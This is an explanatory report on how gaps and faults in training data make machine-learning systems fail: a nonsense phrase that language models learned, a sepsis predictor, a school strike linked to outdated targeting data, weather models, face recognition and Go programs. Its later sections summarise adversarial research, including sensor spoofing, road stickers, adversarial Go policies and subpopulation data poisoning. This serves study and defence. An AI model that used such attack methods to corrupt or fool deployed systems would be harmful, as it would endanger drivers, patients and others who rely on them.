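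"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two articles from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. Digitising the two-column pages joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other. Decades later, the phrase appeared again in papers by Iranian scientists, apparently because of a translation error. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

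Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original articles to continue. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared models trained on different collections and identified Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages, as the most likely source. They could not confirm this directly because the companies do not publish their training data.

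This record fault lasted because, unlike the wrong label on a clear 50 sign, almost nothing in the data contradicted it, since scientists have no reason to write about a method that does not exist. Finding the phrase in a new paper does not prove that a language model wrote it, because the authors may have made the translation error themselves or copied it from an earlier paper.

### The Epic sepsis model

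Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that uses patients' records to warn staff when sepsis seems likely. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's warnings across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

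The model's area under the curve was 0.63. This is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis above one without, so guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

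The study measured how badly the model performed, not why. Later writers have offered several causes, and some fit the evidence better than others.

One possible explanation is a change in the patients. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and other colleagues found that the model's daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. But the pandemic cannot explain the poor result in Michigan, because the data from there ended before it began.

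A model can also become less accurate when the format of the records it uses changes. For *AI gone astray*, an investigation for the health news site STAT, Ross (2022) worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to test sepsis prediction on older hospital data. Accuracy fell sharply over the years, and they attributed part of the decline to a switch in the codes hospitals use for diagnoses. However, the team had to build an approximation of Epic's model because the original is proprietary, so the experiment doesn't establish what went wrong in Michigan.

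The third explanation is that the model partly detects doctors' suspicions. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood tests and drugs, and a model can use those orders in the records as clues. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested Epic's model on Michigan patients and found that its accuracy dropped to around chance when they counted only the predictions made before doctors had recognised the illness. Their study has the advantage of testing the actual model. If this explanation is right, the records were correct but contained too little evidence of sepsis before anyone had noticed it.

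### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report from October, puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

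The building stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Military Times describes satellite images, analysed by Amnesty International, that show it was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A record that treated it as part of the base could therefore have been accurate at first and then outdated for a decade.

Several news reports suggest that an outdated record contributed to the strike. In March, two sources told Reuters that old targeting data might explain it (The Times of Israel, *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*). CNN's sources said US Central Command had set the coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026), and the military opened a formal investigation.

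These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but a UN fact-finding mission reached a similar conclusion in September. *UN mission*, in the Times of Israel, reports that the mission found the United States had failed to update its targeting databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective. The school had operated since 2016 and had murals, signs and a playground that identified it. The mission interviewed 73 people for its wider inquiry into Iran and used satellite images and video. It considered the strike a likely war crime, but its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court's. The Pentagon declined to comment on the findings and said its own investigation was continuing.

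Someone could have caught the error. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's software for preparing targets had flagged old information for re-checking, and that commanders in a hurry set the alerts aside. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports, citing CNN's sources, that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, and that much of the remaining data was over ten years old. The sources also said that a separate surveillance tool had detected changes at the compound, but the finding never reached the main targeting database.

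The role of AI is much less certain. The military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine satellite images with other intelligence and propose targets. According to Military Times, the system includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which helps rank targets. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other software were to blame, and that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with other software to identify points of interest.

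*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the analysts compiling target lists by hand. They think a program comparing old and new satellite images could have spotted the new wall. CNN later reported that a tool apparently did spot changes but nobody acted on them, which weakens this argument for more automation. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images.

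Human error and over-reliance on AI are compatible explanations. A program that ranks targets from a list passes on the list's mistakes, and a person may check a target less carefully after software has ranked it highly. But no published official finding establishes whether AI selected or ranked this target, or whether anyone would have caught the mistake without AI. In July, the Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the investigation's findings. The Straits Times reported that officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. It was still unpublished nine months into the war, according to The Atlantic, as relayed by Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*.

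### Attacks that look like faults

Nobody has suggested that an enemy planted the error in Minab or Cloudflare's duplicate rows, but some attackers do try to produce the signal of a broken sensor. They don't need access to the training data or the vehicle's software to do it.

A bright light can blind a camera, just as low sun can. Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this on a commercial driver-assistance camera in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. They also made a lidar detect objects that weren't there. A lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, so it can register a pulse from another laser as a reflection.

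False lidar reflections don't necessarily fool the model that interprets them. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found that simply adding points to the signal failed to make Baidu's Apollo driving software detect a fake obstacle. When they used the model to work out where to put the points, they succeeded about 75% of the time. Wrong labels follow the same pattern, as errors chosen by an attacker do more damage than the same number of random ones.

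An attacker can also imitate dropout. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits a lidar's signal filtering to make it discard genuine reflections. The attack removed 90% of a chosen obstacle's points in 92.7% of attempts. The car's software would receive an empty patch of road, which is more dangerous than a total failure because the rest of the picture looks normal.

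Other attacks use marks that a passer-by would take for dirt or vandalism. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed road patches that resembled stains and tested them on software that keeps a car in its lane. In 80 scenarios built from real drives, the patches made the software steer the car out of its lane more than 97.5% of the time. This took 0.9 seconds on average, less than a typical driver needs to react.

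In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) report that black and white stickers resembling graffiti made a road-sign recogniser misread a stop sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. However, they had trained the recogniser themselves and knew how it worked.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published sign attacks on commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign once they have detected it. To hide a sign from one of these systems, an attacker has to prevent detection throughout the car's approach.

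## Why do systems fail on situations their data leave out?

Training determines a model's output only for situations that have examples in the data. In other situations, the output depends on what the model learned from those examples, which may not apply, and often nothing in the output indicates a problem. Every finite dataset leaves something out, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much.

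### How much a sample misses

If a situation makes up a share p of all cases, a randomly chosen example omits it with probability 1 − p, and n independent examples all omit it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If one sign in 100,000 is lit by an ambulance's blue light, a random collection of 100,000 photographs of signs has a 37% chance of containing no such picture. Tripling the collection cuts that chance to 5%, but the larger collection would still contain only about three such pictures on average.

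A single gap of this size hardly matters, but there can be many. If 1,000 situations each occur on one sign in 100,000, together they account for 1% of the signs that cars pass. About 370 of these situations will be missing from the collection, and roughly one sign in 270 on the road will show one of the missing situations.

Nobody can count the missing situations directly, but their total share can be estimated. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimate needs only K₁, the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the data:

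estimated share of cases whose kind is missing = K₁/n

If a training example is the only one of its kind, it would have been new to a system trained on the other examples. This is true of K₁ of the n examples, so the next case has about a K₁/n chance of being new. If kind j has frequency p_j, the expected share of cases whose kind is missing from the training set is the sum of p_j(1 − p_j)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected value of K₁/n is the same sum with n − 1 in place of n, and the two differ by at most 1/n. In Feldman's worked case, 17% of the examples were the only one of their kind, so about 17% of new cases would be of a kind that the training set lacks.

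Suppose the makers of the road-sign recogniser sort their 100,000 photographs by sign, weather and light, and 2,000 combinations occur only once. The estimate is then 2%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, where n is the number of photographs. For 100,000 photographs, the typical error is about 0.25 percentage points, which is small beside an estimate of 2% but more than ten times an estimate of 0.02%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* (2014) notes that no method can guarantee a small relative error without assumptions about the distribution.

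No two photographs are identical, so the makers also have to decide how similar two must be to count as the same kind. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimate by counting the examples that are further than a distance r from all the others, but the result depends on the choice of r.

A more serious limitation is that the estimate covers only situations that the data missed by chance. The survey cars did little winter driving, so nobody can work out from counts of their pictures how many signs will be under snow in January.

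### How an average hides the gap

Suppose the recogniser misreads 2% of signs in the situations that make up 98% of traffic, and 40% of signs in the rest. Its overall error is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 2.8%. A recogniser that misreads 2.8% of signs in every situation would have the same overall error.

Relying on the average error can also lead developers to neglect rare situations. Halving the error in those situations, from 40% to 20%, reduces the overall error to 2.4%. Cutting the error in ordinary situations from 2% to 1.5% reduces it slightly further, to 2.3%, and developers have far more examples of ordinary situations to work with.

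### What the model does without examples

Two models that give the same outputs on every training example have the same training loss, even if one classifies a snow-covered 50 sign as 50 and the other as 30. The data therefore give no reason to prefer either model. Which model the makers get depends on the network's design and random starting point.

*The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (2021) describes how different versions of one AI system produced three vastly different damage predictions for the same hypothetical earthquake near Seattle. The paper also warns that machine learning components of weather models often perform poorly when they are trained on one hemisphere and used in the other, where many variables change sign.

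A model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label in the collected data but not in general. The silence at the start of the ASVspoof recordings was one. Suppose every 30 sign in the road collection stands among houses and every 80 sign in open country. The recogniser can lower its loss by using the houses instead of the digits, and it may then read a 30 sign at rural roadworks as 80. This shortcut depends on a coverage gap. Adding a few hundred pictures of 30 signs in open country would penalise a model that relied on houses, but adding thousands more from the same villages would not.

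The recogniser's confidence may not fall on unfamiliar inputs either. To tell two kinds of sign apart, a typical network computes a score s and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 2 gives 88%, 4 gives 98% and 10 gives 99.995%. The score reflects how strongly the picture shows the features that distinguished the two kinds in the training examples, not how much it resembles those examples. A strange picture that exaggerates one of these features can therefore get a higher probability than an ordinary sign.

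Separate detectors can look for unfamiliar inputs, often by measuring how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), these methods find obvious outliers but are poor at detecting subtle differences in how an image was taken.

It is hard to prove that missing data caused a particular accident. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using the Autopilot driver-assistance system left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit a crash cushion damaged in an earlier collision. The driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2020 that the car's collision-avoidance systems neither gave a warning nor braked, and that Tesla had not designed them to detect such a cushion. The board concluded that the probable cause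 was Autopilot steering the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, together with a distracted driver who relied on it too much. Its statement of probable cause does not mention training data, so although the system could not handle the situation, the crash does not show that more training images would have prevented it.

### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Researchers can test the effect of a gap in the data directly by creating one. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. FourCastNet learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

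The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. The researchers made five training sets from data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each, giving each network different random starting parameters. They then tested all 25 networks on the 20 storms between 2018 and 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class, which they defined as a pressure below 970 hectopascals (hPa) in ERA5. To allow for uncertainty about the starting weather, they ran each forecast from 51 slightly different initial states.

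| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same as Full |
| No strong cyclones | The quarter of the data with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Storms almost stop strengthening near the limit of the training data |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | The same, but only in the western Pacific | Much better for Pacific storms than with no strong cyclones anywhere |
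| No strong Atlantic cyclones | The same, but only in the North Atlantic | Much better for Atlantic storms than with no strong cyclones anywhere |

Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour within a day in 2023. Nearly all 255 forecasts from the networks trained on full data predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. These forecasts described a moderate Category 3 storm and showed no sign of error.

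The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the networks trained without strong cyclones had some skill for the first day, but the strengthening they predicted slowed sharply near 988 hPa. They predicted weakening if the storm was already stronger at the start than any in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

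Networks that had lost the same amount of data at random did well, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. The networks trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones, so anyone comparing only the usual scores would have missed the problem.

Those networks had trained on many storms with pressures below 988 hPa, all of them outside the tropics. These storms did not help, apparently because they work differently from tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics are driven by temperature contrasts, and their winds can be light even where pressure is very low. Tropical cyclones are driven by heat from condensing moisture, and their winds are strongest near the centre.

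Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean predicted that every storm tested there would strengthen, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as those trained on the full data. A gap therefore does less damage when the data include events elsewhere that behave in the same way.

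Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts matched the physical balance between pressure and wind around a cyclone. The forecasts did not match it near the centre, even when the network was trained on the full data, so this defect cannot explain why only some networks failed. The researchers expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but the study tested only one model and one kind of storm.

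### Do larger and more varied datasets close the gap?

The results from the two oceans suggest that a larger and more varied dataset would help, because it is more likely to contain something similar to any new situation. A later study by Sun and others, described in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It found that two AI models forecast the 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. The study attributes this success to the models having trained on similar events in other regions.

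Messori and colleagues describe the broadest test, in which Zhongwei Zhang and others (2026) compared three AI models with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The data for 2020 alone included 162,751 local heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The AI models were mostly more accurate over all forecasts but less accurate on the records, and the further a record exceeded the old one, the more they underestimated it.

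Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that this test would make even an ideal forecast of the average look bad. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40°C. The best single forecast is 38°C, but a tester who looks only at days that reach 40°C will find it two degrees too low every time. The researchers instead tested four AI systems that produce many possible forecasts, and counted false alarms as well as missed records. For heat and cold records in 2022, these systems beat the European Centre's physics-based equivalent at almost every record-breaking margin and forecast length. For wind, the advantage shrank at larger margins and longer forecast lengths.

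*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found the same for record heat in every region it considered, and weather station readings confirmed it. However, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) concludes that the physics-based and AI models it compared contain similar information about extremes, and that different scores penalise their errors differently. Van Velthoven and colleagues attribute part of the AI advantage on heat to the physics-based system forecasting large records too often.

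The newer results are good evidence that AI models can forecast conditions that break local records. They do not refute the result of the cyclone experiment, which removed strong cyclones in every region from the training data. A temperature that breaks the record for one place in one month may be ordinary elsewhere in the training data, so in most of the newer tests the model still has relevant examples to learn from.

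More data also cannot correct an error that all the data share. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that a recent AI system located cyclones better than the European Centre's physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared in 2025. But the comparison included two AI systems, and both tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Both had first learned from the ERA5 weather dataset, which understates cyclone winds, and their storms remained closer in strength to ERA5's even after further training on other data. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove ERA5 is the cause.

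### Subgroups hidden inside a label

Unlike the cyclone researchers, who knew what they had removed, developers often don't know which subpopulations their data contain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, at the centre of the lung or near its edge. A model can detect the common types but miss a rare one.

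Researchers used three methods to compare how well medical imaging models performed on different subsets of cases. They added finer labels to the test cases, had people look for patterns in the models' mistakes, and used a program to group similar images and compare error rates between groups. Performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subsets. In one example, a model was trained to detect collapsed lungs, and many of the X-rays showed a drain that doctors had already inserted as treatment. The model did much worse on patients without a drain, who had the most to gain from a diagnosis.

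*Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes failures in medical imaging that concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic subgroups, often because networks rely on shortcuts such as marks particular to one hospital. The categories in patients' records, such as age and sex, do not always match these subgroups. Grouping images by the network's internal representation can also miss them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* points out that training encourages networks to ignore details irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the representation may omit the detail that distinguishes the failures.

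### False matches in face recognition

Demographic groups are easier to define than hidden medical subgroups, and the best-known measurements of how error rates differ between them come from face recognition. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The highest error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two face collections commonly used as benchmarks. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the study prompted NIST to start measuring demographic differences in face recognition.

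The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how well software identifies people, which is a different task from classifying faces as male or female. It tested the software that UK police use to search custody photographs. This software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns the matches above a threshold. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, black and white people. The volunteer's own picture was in the database for some searches but not for others, in which any match was false.

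| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the average rate was 2.7%, but the rate was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so a test in which the database always included the person being searched for would have shown almost no difference between groups.

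The laboratory measured these differences but did not attribute them to the training data. Too few training pictures of a group could cause them, but so could other factors, such as how cameras expose darker skin. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can have a greater effect on who appears among the candidates than the software's bias does.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match in this test, but the software then missed about 8% of the people in the database. Police had resisted a similar trade-off. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory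 facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before.

The software dates from 2020. Its maker has since updated the algorithm several times, and its results in NIST's tests have improved, according to Biometric Update. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the Home Office said it had bought a replacement with "no statistically significant bias". There could still be a real difference, because a small test can miss one. At 0.85, the laboratory found a false-match rate of 0.6% for black people and 0.0% for white people, and judged the variation too small to be statistically significant.

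False matches can lead to arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* says that most known cases in the United States have involved people who are not white, but it also describes a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail for bank fraud in a state she had never visited.

A higher false-match rate for one group is also a security weakness, because it makes impersonation easier. Suppose a face lock opens for one stranger in 10,000 on average, but for one in 100 when the owner and the stranger both belong to a particular group. If 100 strangers from that group try to open a group member's lock, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, compared with 1% at the average rate. Because an intruder can choose whom to impersonate, the lock's security depends on the false-match rate for the worst-served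 group rather than the average.

### What generated data do to rare cases

Developers increasingly train models on data generated by other models, and this can make rare cases disappear. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 pictures contains one of a 50 sign in the blue light of an ambulance. A generator that has learned every frequency exactly produces 100,000 new pictures at random, and the next generator learns only from those. There is a 37% chance that the new set contains no such picture, in which case later generators have no example to learn from. The chance that the case has disappeared rises to 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

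A real generator also makes errors, and one that favours typical outputs will lose rare cases faster. Sun and colleagues cite research showing that repeatedly training generative models on their own output leads to model collapse, a progressive loss of quality and variety. If developers keep the original pictures in every training set, the rare one cannot vanish, though its share of the set can shrink.

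Developers can also generate rare cases. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a weather model to search for small changes to the conditions before Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm took a path similar to that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other uses.

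Giving rare examples more weight in training cannot help when the data contain none. Sun and colleagues consider physics-based models a more promising source of the missing storms than generative AI, which researchers had not yet shown to produce realistic extremes beyond its own training data. They warn that even a realistic storm could teach the forecasting model to make physically impossible forecasts if it fits poorly into the surrounding weather.

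## How do attackers use what the data leave out?

Attackers can exploit a gap in the training data by giving a trained model an input unlike anything in that data, or by adding their own training data on a subject where few other examples contradict it. Rare examples in the data also create a privacy risk, because a model that has memorised a person's record may reveal it.

### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

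Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. The best programs are far stronger than any human. They learn by self-play, training on games against themselves, so their data contain mainly positions that two copies of the same strong player would reach. Almost none of Go's about 10^172 possible positions ever occur in training.

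In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could get the output of KataGo's network for any position, but it could not read or change the network's parameters.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search (simulating possible continuations before each move). It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

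The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary against the patched program. This adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and leaving it undefended until the adversary could capture the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move.

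Even amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. Its strategy also worked against other superhuman programs it had never played. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several such programs consistently, without a computer's help.

KataGo's results against strong players are weak evidence of how it plays in positions that only a strange opponent would aim for, and in Go the opponent chooses half the moves. In practice, self-play corrects only the mistakes that a copy of the same program happens to exploit, although idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. If neither copy ever threatens a ring, for example, neither loses a game by misjudging rings.

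### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developer responded by adding the missing positions to its training data. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the ring attack, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But when that adversary was trained further against the new KataGo, its win rate rose to 92%. It needed only a slight variation on its old strategy and 8% of the computing power that the defence had used.

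They also tried nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. After each round, KataGo won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained on when it had enough search, but new adversaries still beat the final version.

| Version of KataGo | How the new adversary won | KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
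|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Captured a ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Induced KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Captured a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | Captured a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Captured a long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Captured a ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |

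The defences did help. At high levels of search, the new adversaries won less often than the original one had against an undefended KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues think the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But a superhuman program that loses 42% of its games to an opponent that plays badly still has a serious weakness.

For their last defence, the researchers tried a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches and so might have trouble following a large ring. They trained a professional-strength Go program that used a vision transformer instead, but ring attacks beat it too.

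With the network type ruled out, they consider self-play a likely cause, though they did not test this directly. A lack of examples cannot fully explain the losses, because KataGo still lost to new kinds of ring after training on many games that contained rings. To a human player, these variations differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo's network apparently learned to handle particular rings instead of rings in general. The weather networks did better, since training on strong cyclones in one ocean helped them forecast strong cyclones in another. The gap that a new example fills therefore depends on what the model learns from it, which people can easily misjudge.

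### Marines and a cardboard box

People can also evade a detector by behaving in ways that its training data did not include. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a detection system on marines who walked around in front of it. Eight marines then tried to reach the system without setting it off, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

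This is an anecdote that Scharre heard from a DARPA official, but it shows how little an attacker may need to know. The Go adversary played a huge number of training games against KataGo, whereas the marines only had to guess which movements the engineers had left out.

### Poisoning one subpopulation

An attacker who can alter the training data does not have to search for a failure, and can create one where it will attract little attention. In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker tries to make a model fail on one subpopulation while it works normally on everything else. Jagielski and colleagues formalised this attack in 2021, according to Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*. Some poisoning lowers a model's accuracy everywhere, which its makers will probably notice. Other attacks change the answer for one particular input, which the attacker has to know in advance.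 Someone who poisons a subpopulation, such as road signs under snow, needs only a description of the group, and the attack then works on snowy signs that nobody has photographed yet. Researchers measure the harm as

target damage = clean model's accuracy on the subpopulation − poisoned model's accuracy on the subpopulation

Small subpopulations seem the easiest to attack. If a model handles each subpopulation separately and adopts the majority label in each, like the learner in Diochnos's example, an attacker would need to change 11 labels to control the answer for the 20 snowy signs, but 2,501 for a group of 5,000 clear signs. Jagielski and colleagues proved that an attacker can make a learner of this kind misclassify its smallest subpopulation with probability above one half, and Gupta and colleagues extended the result to subpopulations of any size.

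In real models, the examples in one subpopulation affect the answers for others. Two experimental studies tested whether small subpopulations are still easier to attack.

### Why size is a poor guide

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how many poisoned examples, as a share of the clean training set, an attacker must add before a model misclassifies half of a chosen group. They used linear models, which separate two categories with a straight boundary. They generated 1,430 artificial datasets and attacked 12,317 groups within them.

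Where the two categories overlapped, nearly every group was easy to attack and the groups differed only slightly. In one such dataset, attacking even the hardest group took poison equal to 3.5% of the clean data. The groups differed much more where the categories were well separated, and in one of those datasets the amount of poison ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%.

The size of a group did not predict how hard it was to attack, and neither did the clean model's accuracy on it. The best predictor was a comparison between two models:

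resistance = loss on the clean data of the best model that misclassifies the group − loss on the clean data of the clean model

Some of the models the researchers tried got at least half of the group wrong. The "best model that misclassifies the group" here means the one of these with the lowest loss on the clean data. If its loss is barely higher than the clean model's, the rest of the data do little to hinder the attack.

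Suppose an attacker wants the road-sign recogniser to read snowy 50 signs as 30. A model can do this and still read every sign without snow correctly, so its loss on the full collection hardly changes. But a model that misread a 50 sign when it leaned slightly to the left would probably also misread many upright ones, which would contradict thousands of correct labels and raise its loss. Leaning signs might therefore be much harder to attack than snowy ones, even if they were just as rare.

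The same pattern appeared in the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Rose and colleagues compared two similarly sized groups of women in clerical jobs, both of which the clean model classified perfectly. Nothing in the groups' descriptions suggested that one would be harder to attack, but the attack on women recorded as "unmarried" needed poison equal to only 2% of the training data, while the attack on those recorded as "not in family" needed 7%.

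Accidental faults also made deliberate attacks easier. In the artificial datasets, attacks on a group required less poison on average when more of the labels were random, because noisy labels counteract the poison less. These results come from simple models, and more efficient attacks may exist, so the amount of poison actually required could be lower.

### Larger models and mid-sized groups

Large neural networks, unlike linear models, can fit their decision boundaries around a single group. Gupta and colleagues therefore expected larger models to be easier to poison, and ran 1,626 experiments on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. Their attacker changed a fixed proportion of the labels in each targeted group. At the strongest setting common to all three datasets, the group had two wrong labels for every correct one. At that setting, the average damage to the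 targeted group was higher for the largest model than for the smallest, by 89% on the census data, 45% on the comments and 22% on the photographs.

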